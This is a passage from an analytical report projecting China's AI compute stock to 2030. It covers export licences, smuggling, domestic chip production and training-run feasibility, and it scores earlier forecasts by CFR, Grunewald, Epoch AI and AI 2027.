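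The most direct argument for the licences is revenue. At $30,000 a chip, sales at the cap would bring in about $27 billion, and a 25 per cent tariff would yield nearly $7 billion. Actual sales were far lower, and Nvidia left China out of its forecast for the next quarter without warning of any serious harm. If Nvidia has no spare production capacity and can sell every chip it makes elsewhere, sales to China mostly replace other sales.

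### The case against selling

The strength of the main economic objection, that chips for China take supply from American buyers, also depends on capacity. The H200 needs the same TSMC process family, packaging and memory as Blackwell chips. In January CNAS cited a statement by TSMC's chief executive that the company's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for 2026, and the American memory maker Micron could supply only half to two thirds of what its main customers wanted. CNAS concluded that exporters could not credibly certify that their sales to China would not affect US supply.

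If supply is that tight, selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers and earns Nvidia little extra. If there is spare capacity, the sales would add revenue without taking chips from American buyers. Neither side can therefore assume tight supply when discussing chips and spare capacity when discussing revenue.

Even in the worst case, where memory is the scarcest part, the diversion is small compared with Nvidia's total output. Making 890,000 H200s uses about 5.3 million stacks of HBM, enough for 670,000 Blackwell chips with eight stacks each, ignoring differences in the stacks' capacity. Those chips would be worth about 1.7 million H100e, or 7 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Losing 7 per cent of its compute would set a developer back by less than three weeks at fourfold growth. Diversion is also the smaller effect in the Institute for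 Progress figures, where moving from unlimited to fixed supply lowers the US advantage from 4.0x to 3.3x, while the exports themselves account for most of the fall from 31x. In the growth-ratio test, diversion changes f only slightly, and the chips that China receives have the main effect.

The other objection is that nobody can control what Chinese buyers do with the chips. IAPS argues that an exporter can't confirm where a chip is once it enters China, or who uses it over the cloud. It also points to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The military can therefore benefit without using a licensed chip itself.

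Experience in 2026 supports this objection. About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. In October a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s despite being on the US blacklist, according to *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Nvidia's top lawyer testified that Alibaba and ByteDance had proposed edits to the conditions of sale, according to the same report. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any. Nvidia says its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

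An H200 adds the same amount to the pool whether Tencent or a military university owns it, since neither faces an enforceable limit on what it trains. The objection matters more for the design of future licences. Nvidia needs permission for every sale, so BIS could require the chips to have a hardware mechanism that limits their use, and those chips would no longer count as ungoverned. Buyers might refuse them, particularly if Beijing told them to.

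### Low, middle and high paths

The three paths show how much licensed compute enters service in China each year. All of them start with 80,000 H200s in 2026, a number estimated from Nvidia's revenue.

| Year | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 2027 | 0 | 120,000 | 600,000 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 million |
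| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 million |

On the low path, Nvidia's halt is permanent and Beijing never releases the chips in Hong Kong. On the middle path, Beijing admits H200s up to the limit of about 200,000 that The Information reported, and the two governments then fail to agree on a newer chip. On the high path, Beijing releases the 600,000 chips in 2027, and the rest of the approved chips follow in 2028. Washington licenses 890,000 Blackwell chips a year from 2029, each equivalent to 2.5 H100e.

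The table leaves out chips slow enough to need no licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, for over $35 billion. If the card's TPP is below 2,400, where the lower tier of the export rule starts, three million cards would add at most about 450,000 H100e. That upper limit would be more than twice the licensed compute on the middle path, so the orders should have their own line in the table once there is evidence of deliveries.

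The high licence path fits the low or middle smuggling path but not the high one, which assumes that Chinese companies have lost other ways to get American chips. It also fits the high path for rented compute, since a US government willing to sell Blackwell chips to China would probably relax the remote-access rule too.

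## Combining the parts into a projection to 2030

The projection adds up the sources of chips one year at a time:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + Chinese-made chips + smuggled chips + licensed chips.

The projection starts from 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Retirement removes 5 per cent of the opening stock each year in the middle and high cases and 10 per cent in the low case. Rented compute has its own column because the rental paths already give the amount in use at the end of each year.

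The high case combines the high paths for Chinese production, licensed sales and rentals with the middle path for smuggling, because the high smuggling path is inconsistent with the other high paths. The low case uses the low path for every source.

The totals below are calculated from the paths already set out, and no source publishes them. An asterisk marks each year whose production figure is interpolated between two estimates. The first table shows the full middle case, in millions of H100e.

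| Year | Opening stock | Retired | Chinese-made | Smuggled | Licensed | Closing stock | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.80 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 2027 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 2028 | 4.8 | 0.24 | 2.0* | 0.67 | 0 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 7.2 | 0.36 | 3.5* | 0.95 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| 2030 | 11.3 | 0.56 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 18.0 | 5.7 |

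The same calculation gives these closing stocks for all three cases, again in millions of H100e.

| End of year | Low pool | Low rented | Middle pool | Middle rented | High pool | High rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 2027 | 3.2 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 6.1* | 2.8 |
| 2028 | 4.3 | 0.12 | 7.2* | 2.2 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| 2029 | 6.0* | 0.12 | 11.3* | 3.6 | 21.5* | 7.2 |
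| 2030 | 8.4 | 0.12 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 44.9 | 11.5 |
| Growth per year from 2025 | 1.36x | | 1.59x | | 1.90x | |

These growth rates are the values of p used in the growth-ratio test. The middle rate is close to the 1.5x assumed when testing the baseline, but growth is uneven from year to year. The pool grows by 80 per cent in 2026, while Huawei still has foreign memory, and by just under 50 per cent in 2027.

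The projection is much less certain for the later years. Chips that Chinese factories make in 2029 and 2030 account for about half of the pool at the end of 2030 in the middle case and about two thirds in the high case. Most of those chips don't yet have a published specification, and much of the memory capacity they need doesn't exist. In the table, chips also count as working as soon as they are made or bought. In the middle case, if installation took six months, the pool in use in mid-2030 would be 11.3 million H100e instead of 14.3 million.

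If Washington enforces the remote-access rule strictly and companies turn to smugglers, the middle production path combined with high smuggling gives 28.2 million H100e at the end of 2030, plus 0.12 million rented. The middle case gives 23.7 million, including rented compute. Strict enforcement would then have moved compute into China, where Washington can't cut off access to it. This result depends on the doubling of smuggling that the high path assumes from 2027.

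### From a stock to a training run

One H100e running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP. The earlier comparisons used 90 days, so the same pool provides about 11 per cent more compute here.

The whole baseline could therefore perform about 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one run, and a fifth of it about 1.2 × 10²⁷. If the baseline never grows and frontier training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, the frontier passes a fifth of the baseline after 0.66 years, in February 2026, and all of it after ln(12.4)/ln 4, or 1.8 years, in April 2027.

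The next table varies the assumptions for the same static baseline.

| Share of baseline | Utilisation | Length of run | Training compute (FLOP) | When a 4x frontier passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 100 days | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | April 2027 |
| One fifth | 40% | 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | February 2026 |
| One fifth | 20% | 100 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | August 2025 |
| One fifth | 20% | 262 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | May 2026 |
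| One twentieth | 40% | 100 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Before mid-2025 |

Epoch AI's central estimate of the best run length is 262 days. Training for that long more than makes up for halving the utilisation.

### How much of the pool one run could use

A fifth is a generous assumption, because many Chinese owners would have to cooperate to assemble a cluster that one American company can assemble by itself. At the end of 2025 OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e, almost as much as the entire Chinese baseline, and Google had about 5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million.

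Corvino's demand estimate for ChinaTalk spreads China's training across five major developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), ten middle-sized ones and five state or military-linked organisations. He estimated that together they needed about 128,000 H100e for training, or 7 per cent of the baseline. ChinaTalk has argued that China could offset its weaker chips only by concentrating them more than any American developer does, which fierce competition among Chinese firms makes difficult.

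Individual fleets are small beside the total. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek used 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips for its R1 model, 30,000 of them H20s. If each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e and each of the others as one, that is about 24,500 H100e, or 1.4 per cent of the baseline. The 50,000 chips must be DeepSeek's whole fleet, because that many would have supplied the 2.8 million chip-hours disclosed for V3, the model R1 was built on, in less than three days.

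The largest documented run on Chinese chips was also small. *LongCat-2.0* describes a model from Meituan, the Chinese food-delivery company, that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token (unit of text). Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, inferred from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs are equivalent to about 17,000 H100e, less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

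Cunningham estimated the training compute using the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, this gives about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. A fifth of the baseline could do more than a hundred times as much computation as this run in 100 days. So far, then, the compute that one developer controls or chooses to commit has limited the size of Chinese training runs much more than the size of the national pool has.

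Differences between chips set a more physical limit. Cunningham notes that processors from different makers use different software, networks and number formats, so a developer can't simply combine them in one tightly synchronised cluster. Some Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different kinds of chip, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makers' hardware. The largest uniform group in the baseline is the Ascend 910C, with about 500,000 H100e, or 28 per cent. A training run that used a fifth of the baseline, all of it 910Cs, would need 72 per cent of the 910Cs ever made.

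Future production won't remove this limit. On the central path, Huawei's entire output for 2028 is about 1.4 million H100e, just under a fifth of the pool at the end of that year. A uniform cluster using a fifth of the pool would therefore require a whole year of Huawei's production to go to one customer.

The cluster would also be far larger than anything Huawei connects at full speed today. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100e, so a fifth of the 2025 baseline would equal 88 SuperPoDs. According to Epoch AI, the chips in even a single SuperPoD can't all communicate at full bandwidth at once. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends heavily on whether the software can keep most communication between nearby chips.

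Spreading a run over several sites makes this harder. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates in step, and ChinaTalk warns that late updates can slow the model's learning or stop it altogether. OpenAI and Google have trained models across clusters, but there is little public evidence that Chinese developers have. Renting a single large site abroad avoids the problem. A ChinaTalk reader responded to Zakaria's doubts about latency by arguing that rules on sending Chinese user data abroad were the bigger barrier. Even so, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

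Inference and training compete for the same chips. Corvino estimated that inference needed 431,000 H100e in 2025 and noted that worldwide use of AI, measured in tokens, had been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese demand grew that fast in 2026, inference would need about 2.2 million H100e, two thirds of the middle pool at the end of the year. A training run using a fifth of the pool would then take about 60 per cent of the remaining chips. This projection is probably too pessimistic, because better software can reduce the number of chips needed per token.

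The final run also accounts for only part of a development programme's compute, perhaps a fifth or less by Cunningham's estimate. If it is a fifth, a programme whose final run uses a fifth of the pool for 100 days needs as much compute in total as the entire pool supplies in 100 days.

Beijing has some of the means to force the concentration of compute that the market doesn't produce. Officials have pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and in a leaked, unverified transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that his company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. But that allocation is equivalent to only 8,000 to 12,000 H100e, depending on the chip model. A fifth remains a fair estimate of the share a determined national project might use, while the share Chinese developers have been shown to use is 1 per cent.

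### What the chips deliver in training

Forty per cent utilisation is also optimistic for much of the pool. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's account of training a model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, reports 30 per cent model FLOP utilisation (MFU). MFU counts only the operations the model requires, not those repeated to save memory.

MFU doesn't include the days when a cluster is down. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress for 40 to 75 per cent of the time, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and communication delays. Multiplying by an MFU of 30 per cent gives an effective utilisation of 12 to 23 per cent. His central estimate of 1.7 million chip-days for LongCat-2.0 implies about 20 per cent. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or what utilisation it achieved.

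Training runs on Nvidia's newest chips don't always reach 40 per cent MFU either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 per cent for steady pre-training on Nvidia B300s, and 18 per cent when the average includes the warm-up after restarts. If frontier developers also fall below 40 per cent, they need more chips for a run of a given size, but China still has to match the same number of FLOP.

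Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more in training than in specifications. On the H100e scale, an Nvidia GB300 is worth about five Ascend 950DTs. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 has eight to ten times the training throughput of a 950DT, so the 950DT does only 50 to 60 per cent of the training work its H100e value implies. If we count every Chinese-made chip at half its H100e value, the middle pool in mid-2030 shrinks from 14.3 million H100e to about 9 million. This correction overlaps with the one for utilisation, so an analyst should apply only one of them.

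DeepSeek's abandoned attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips suggests that a run can also fail outright. According to the Financial Times account summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascend after it released R1 in January 2025, and the technical problems made it miss its planned May launch. Two months before that account appeared, TechNode relayed a report from The Information that attributed the delay to a shortage of H20s and the chief executive's dissatisfaction with the model. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and they could both be true.

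The evidence from 2026 is better for Huawei. Meituan says LongCat-2.0 finished its full training run without returning to an earlier saved version, although outsiders can't check this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a project that used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to refine an existing model, which takes much less compute than pre-training one. But according to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading developer, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* likewise found that Chinese developers rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

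So the failed R2 run is no longer a reason to value Ascend chips at zero. A reasonable central assumption is that their effective utilisation is about 20 per cent, with 40 per cent as an upper bound for comparison with American clusters.

### The cases against the frontier paths

The dates in the static table are too early for a real pool, because the pool grows while the frontier requirement rises. The next table gives the date when the frontier requirement exceeds what the pool in each case could supply in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Dates between year-ends are interpolations that assume steady growth within the year.

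| Pool | Share used | 2x a year | 3x a year | 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | All | After 2030 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| Low | One fifth | July 2027 | July 2026 | March 2026 |
| Middle | All | After 2030 | February 2029 | January 2028 |
| Middle | One fifth | July 2028 | September 2026 | April 2026 |
| High | All | After 2030 | February 2030 | April 2028 |
| High | One fifth | After 2030 | September 2026 | April 2026 |

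On the 3x and 4x paths, the frontier had passed a fifth of the pool by the autumn of 2026 in every case. The three cases give nearly the same results on these paths because they had barely diverged by then. The choice of case changes the answer for a concentrated effort only on the 2x path. At 20 per cent utilisation, every date in the one-fifth rows for the 3x and 4x paths would fall in 2025.

The cases differ widely by mid-2030. The next table gives the ratio of the whole pool to the frontier requirement at that date. The ratios for a fifth of the pool are one-fifth as large.

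| Pool in mid-2030 (H100e) | 2x a year | 3x a year | 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 7.1 million | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Middle: 14.3 million | 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| High: 31 million | 6.7 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Adding rented compute raises the middle pool in mid-2030 by about a third, to 18.8 million H100e. If the rented chips were as usable as the rest, a 3x frontier would pass the whole middle pool in July 2029, about five months later than without them. The rented chips are probably more usable, since most are recent Nvidia chips in large clusters.

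The Chinese pool can also be compared with the world stock of AI compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia keeps the 63 per cent share of world output that the Institute for Progress used, the world would add roughly 36 million H100e in 2026, 76 million in 2027 (an interpolation) and 158 million in 2028. With the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025, the world stock would reach about 290 million at the end of 2028. The Chinese pool would fall from 9 per cent of the world stock to 2.5 per cent in the middle case, 3.5 per cent in the high case and 1.5 per cent in the low case.

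### What fourfold growth to 2030 would require

On the 4x path, the frontier run of mid-2030 takes about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Completing it in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would require about 150 million H100e. That is a hundred times the size of Colossus 2, more than seven times the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025, and about a year and a half of Nvidia's output at the rate expected for 2028.

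Such a run would occupy about 17 per cent of the world's stock of chips for 100 days if world additions double each year after 2028, or about 28 per cent if additions stay at the 2028 level. Grok 4's compute would have needed a little over 1 per cent for the same time.

Colossus 2 draws about one gigawatt. At the same power per H100e, 150 million H100e would need about 100 gigawatts. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that full gain carried over to training, the run would still need 18 gigawatts, slightly above the top of the range that Epoch AI and EPRI gave for 2030. Training for 262 days instead of 100 would lower the requirement to about 57 million H100e and, with the full Rubin gain, about 7 gigawatts.

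The 4x path is therefore possible only if one developer, or several working together, controls a much larger share of the world's chips than anyone does today. The lowest ratios for China in the table above depend on somebody else building a cluster on that scale. If nobody does, frontier training compute grows more slowly, and the Chinese pool falls behind less quickly even if its own growth rate doesn't rise.

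### The turning point around 2028

Until 2028, almost every factor points to a widening gap. Huawei runs out of foreign memory, while Nvidia moves to much faster chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI estimates 17.5 times for the same year. The first Huawei Ascend chip to come close to the B200, an Nvidia chip from late 2024, is due at the end of 2028.

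After 2028, Chinese memory output could grow quickly enough to reverse the trend and narrow the proportional gap, but only if frontier growth slows to below the pool's growth rate. The pool grows 1.5x to 1.6x a year after 2028 in the middle case, and about 2.1x in both 2029 and 2030 in the high case.

To test this, suppose frontier training compute grows fourfold until mid-2028 and then slows. The table shows the ratio of the whole pool to the frontier requirement.

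| Date and later frontier growth | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mid-2030, after 1.5x a year | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.49 |
| Mid-2030, after 2x a year | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Mid-2030, after 2.5x a year | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

If growth in frontier training compute slows to 2.5x, the rate at which the world has recently added chips, the ratio keeps falling in every case. At 2x, the ratio in the high case falls to 0.80 by mid-2029 and then starts to recover. At 1.5x, which is within the range that *Slowdown After 2028* projects, the ratio starts to recover in mid-2028 in the middle and high cases but keeps falling in the low case.

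The absolute gap can widen even when the ratio improves. In the middle case with 1.5x growth, the ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.68 between mid-2028 and mid-2030, while the shortfall nearly doubles, from 3.4 to 6.6 million H100e.

Epoch AI's optimistic scenario can make Huawei's recovery look stronger than it is, because its figure of 12 to 18 per cent compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept growing at the rate Epoch AI expects between 2026 and 2028, about 2.1x a year, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 3 to 4 per cent of Nvidia's. That is about the same as in 2026, so Huawei would only make up what it had lost since then.

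The turning point comes earlier for inference, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output using domestic memory will rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth.

### Which inputs matter most

One fifth of the middle pool in mid-2030, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, gives a ratio of 0.08 against a 3x frontier. The inputs can be ranked by varying each one alone from this baseline across its plausible range, then dividing the highest resulting ratio by the lowest.

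| Input | Range | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier growth | 2x to 4x a year | 32-fold |
| Share of the pool in one run | 1% to 28% | about 30-fold |
| Effective utilisation | 12% to 40% | 3.3-fold |
| Chinese chip production | Low to high path | 2.6-fold |
| Length of the run | 100 to 262 days | 2.6-fold |
| Compute of the frontier run in mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 2-fold |
| Smuggling | Low to high path | 1.9-fold |
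| Rented compute, if included | Low to high path | 1.6-fold |
| Licensed chips | Low to high path | 1.3-fold |
| Baseline | 0.9 to 3.6 million H100e | 1.2-fold |
| Retirement | 0 to 10% a year | 1.2-fold |

The range for the share of the pool runs from what Meituan used to every 910C in the baseline. Someone who expects a government in a hurry to use far more than 1 per cent of the pool could start the range at 10 per cent. Varying the share would then have about a threefold effect, similar to that of utilisation.

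Together, the factors that determine the size of the pool matter less than either of the top two inputs. The low and high cases differ in production, smuggling, licences and retirement at once, but the resulting pools in mid-2030 differ only 4.4-fold. Licences, which take up much of the political debate, rank near the bottom, largely because even the high path adds only 5.3 million H100e over five years.

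Which uncertainty matters most depends on the date of the projection, because growth rates compound. The difference between frontier training compute growing 2x a year and 4x a year is fourfold by mid-2027 and 32-fold three years later. For a projection to next year, it would help most to know who owns the largest uniform clusters in China and what utilisation they achieve. For 2030, better evidence on frontier growth would help more than a more exact count of Chinese chips.

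## Checking earlier projections and updating this one

Several researchers forecast China's compute for 2025 or 2026, and their mistakes show where a projection like this one is likely to go wrong. Few of the outcomes are public. Nvidia reports its sales to China, but Huawei does not report how many AI chips it makes, so analysts can only check forecasts of its output against later estimates.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

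Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, used a simulation to forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. His central estimate was about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected licensed H200s to provide about 60 per cent of the total and Ascends made in China about 25 per cent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made for Huawei through intermediaries. He left out rented compute because the renter does not own the chips.

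The interval implies that he thought a Chinese block on imports was very unlikely. Without the H200s, the other sources total about 128,000 B300-equivalents, which is below the bottom of the interval. A year with almost no H200s would fall within the interval only if another source supplied much more than he expected.

To compare the forecast with later figures, we have to convert its unit. One B300 equals about 3.8 H100e on the TPP scale but only 2.5 at 8-bit precision. A reader asked Grunewald for the number of chips or a conversion table, because his summary had neither. The table uses the TPP scale.

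| Source | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | Later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 21,000 | −171,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 80,000 | 232,000 | +152,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 48,000 | 90,000 | +42,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 343,000 | +23,000 |

Grunewald's projected total is almost exactly right, but only because two large errors cancel. China received about a ninth of the H200s projected, while Huawei made almost three times as much compute as projected.

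The later figures are also uncertain. The H200 figure assumes that all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales came from H200s, but that sum also covers other Hopper products, according to Financial Express. The Huawei figure is Epoch AI's estimate for a year that is not over, and some of those chips contain foreign dies that Grunewald would have put in the third row. The smuggling figure is this projection's middle path, since nobody has yet measured smuggling in 2026. The table also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, which Grunewald's summary does not mention. One of them, Cambricon, aimed to make half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Adding this projection's estimate for all these competitors raises the total to about 400,000, which is still well inside Grunewald's interval.

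The score for the H200s depends on what counts as acquiring a chip. China began admitting H200s in the summer under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. If Chinese companies already own the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources counted in Hong Kong, they acquired about 180,000 B300-equivalents in all, and Grunewald's forecast was nearly correct. Nvidia's reported sales are too small to include that many chips, so the lower figure is more likely.

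Grunewald's error about Huawei had a different cause. He expected a shortage of HBM to limit the number of Ascends, but it limited only those that use HBM. The 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 use a different type of memory. Their combined compute equals that of about 100,000 B300s, which is two thirds of the gap between the forecast and the later estimate.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output

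The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published two projections for Huawei chips in December 2025. The median case was 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. The aggressive case was twice as many each year. The table converts both cases to H100e, counting a 910C as 0.79 and a 950 as 0.5.

| Year and unit | CFR median case | CFR aggressive case | Epoch AI's later estimate |
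|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, chips | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 320,000 | 630,000 | about 550,000 |
| 2026, chips | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2026, H100e | 650,000 | 1.3 million | 880,000 |

For 2025, CFR's "very aggressive" case matched Epoch AI's later estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is halfway between CFR's median and aggressive cases in number of chips, but closer to the median case in compute. The aggressive case is a third above Epoch AI's estimate in chips and nearly half above it in H100e. The gap is larger in compute because CFR assumed that half of the 2026 chips would be 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects less than a third.

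CFR described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate for 2025, but estimates above 400,000 were already available. In May, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported a forecast of 700,000 from the Japanese securities firm Mizuho. In September, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. CFR cited SemiAnalysis for a much lower number, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues gave a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026, so CFR may have given the wrong year for the estimate.

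That 2026 estimate now looks inaccurate too. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall once the foreign memory ran out, but Epoch AI now expects it to nearly double. The earlier forecast assumed no smuggling, and its estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support was close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. It did not account for the foreign memory left over for 2026 or the large number of chips that Huawei would make without HBM.

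CFR's main conclusion held up despite its errors. Even in its aggressive case, CFR expected Huawei to make only 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4 per cent. CFR assumed too many chips for both companies in that case, so the ratio was more accurate than either company's figure.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an earlier essay on Epoch AI's site, has a similar record. It reported that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascends in 2025, though it said actual production might be lower than the target. Patel and colleagues later counted 507,000 Ascends for 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is now twice the target.

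The essay also noted that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown 24 per cent a year, compared with 13 per cent for other chips. If that continued, Chinese chips could match the others by the next generation, though Blablová and Rahman warned that controls on HBM were an obstacle. The warning proved more accurate than the extrapolation, as Huawei's 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, half that of Nvidia's B300. Their broader forecast, that China would stay at least one generation behind, has held so far.

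### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The first figure was close, since King counts about 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. The second now looks too low, because Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output implies roughly 56 million H100e at the end of 2026.

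Dean expected Chinese users' share of the world's compute, including chips they rent abroad, to stay at about 13 per cent. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e was 14 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, or 13 per cent after removing chips as slow as the H20, which Dean's definition excludes.

This projection's middle case gives China 4.4 million H100e by the end of 2026, including rented chips, or about 8 per cent of the world total. Dean's figures imply 5.2 million. The forecast of China's own compute was therefore only about a fifth too high, but the forecast of its share was far too high because the rest of the world added chips so quickly. An analyst who projects China's share directly can mistake an error about world output for an error about China.

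The scenario also depends on how far China concentrates its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China 15 per cent of advanced chips and has it start combining them in 2026, until a single national project uses 10 per cent of the world's compute, or two thirds of China's total. No public evidence from 2026 shows concentration on that scale, and the largest documented run on Chinese chips used less than 1 per cent of the 2025 baseline. It is too early to score this fully because the scenario doesn't have the process nearly complete until 2027.

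Dean's forecast of training runs has probably been too high so far. It projected that a leading American developer would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025, twice the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. Its chip estimate was about right, since it gave the leading developer an average of a million H100e during 2025, about what OpenAI had. But Dean assumed that 40 per cent of the leading company's compute would go to training runs, far above the share that Denain and Wu found for OpenAI's final runs. Frontier projections should therefore estimate the share of compute that goes into one run as carefully as the number of chips.

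### Whether policy or engineering caused the larger errors

Errors about policy were larger than errors about engineering, though not by as much as the H200 case alone suggests. Grunewald's forecast overestimated licensed imports by a factor of nine, or about 650,000 H100e, and underestimated Huawei's production by a factor of three, or about 580,000 H100e. If we convert his figures at 8-bit precision instead, the policy error is still larger than the error about Huawei as a ratio (six compared with a little over four), but smaller in H100e. CNAS also underestimated domestic production, expecting Chinese factories to make 390,000 H100e in 2026, about a third of the current estimate.

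CFR's scenario of three million H200 exports in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027 was conditional, so the small number of actual deliveries does not make it a failed forecast. But anyone who treated it as a forecast would have been wrong by 2.9 million H100e for 2026, about seven times the error in CFR's aggressive case for Huawei.

The main mistake about policy in earlier projections was to track US decisions and assume that China would accept whatever chips the US allowed. CFR thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The US then offered a chip with more than six times the processing power, and China restricted that too. China may still be holding out for Blackwell, but its actions fit better with the explanation in a Reuters report carried by CNA, which was that China is reluctant to rely more on American technology.

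Licensed chips reach China only if Washington approves them, Beijing admits them and Nvidia chooses to ship them. If an analyst gives each of these an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is 51 per cent. For an order of 600,000 H200s, the average is about 307,000 chips, but in this example China gets either 600,000 or none. The projection should show both outcomes with their probabilities, because a plan based on the average would be wrong in either case. A simulation can do this by drawing the policy decisions first and the quantities afterwards.

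Forecasting errors about engineering were more gradual. Nearly all the forecasts that turned out wrong had underestimated Huawei, because they treated one bottleneck as a limit on total output and Huawei found a partial way around it. Forecasts for the following year were often wrong by a factor of two or three. This projection's production range for 2030, four years away, is hardly wider, at half to three and a half times the central path, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

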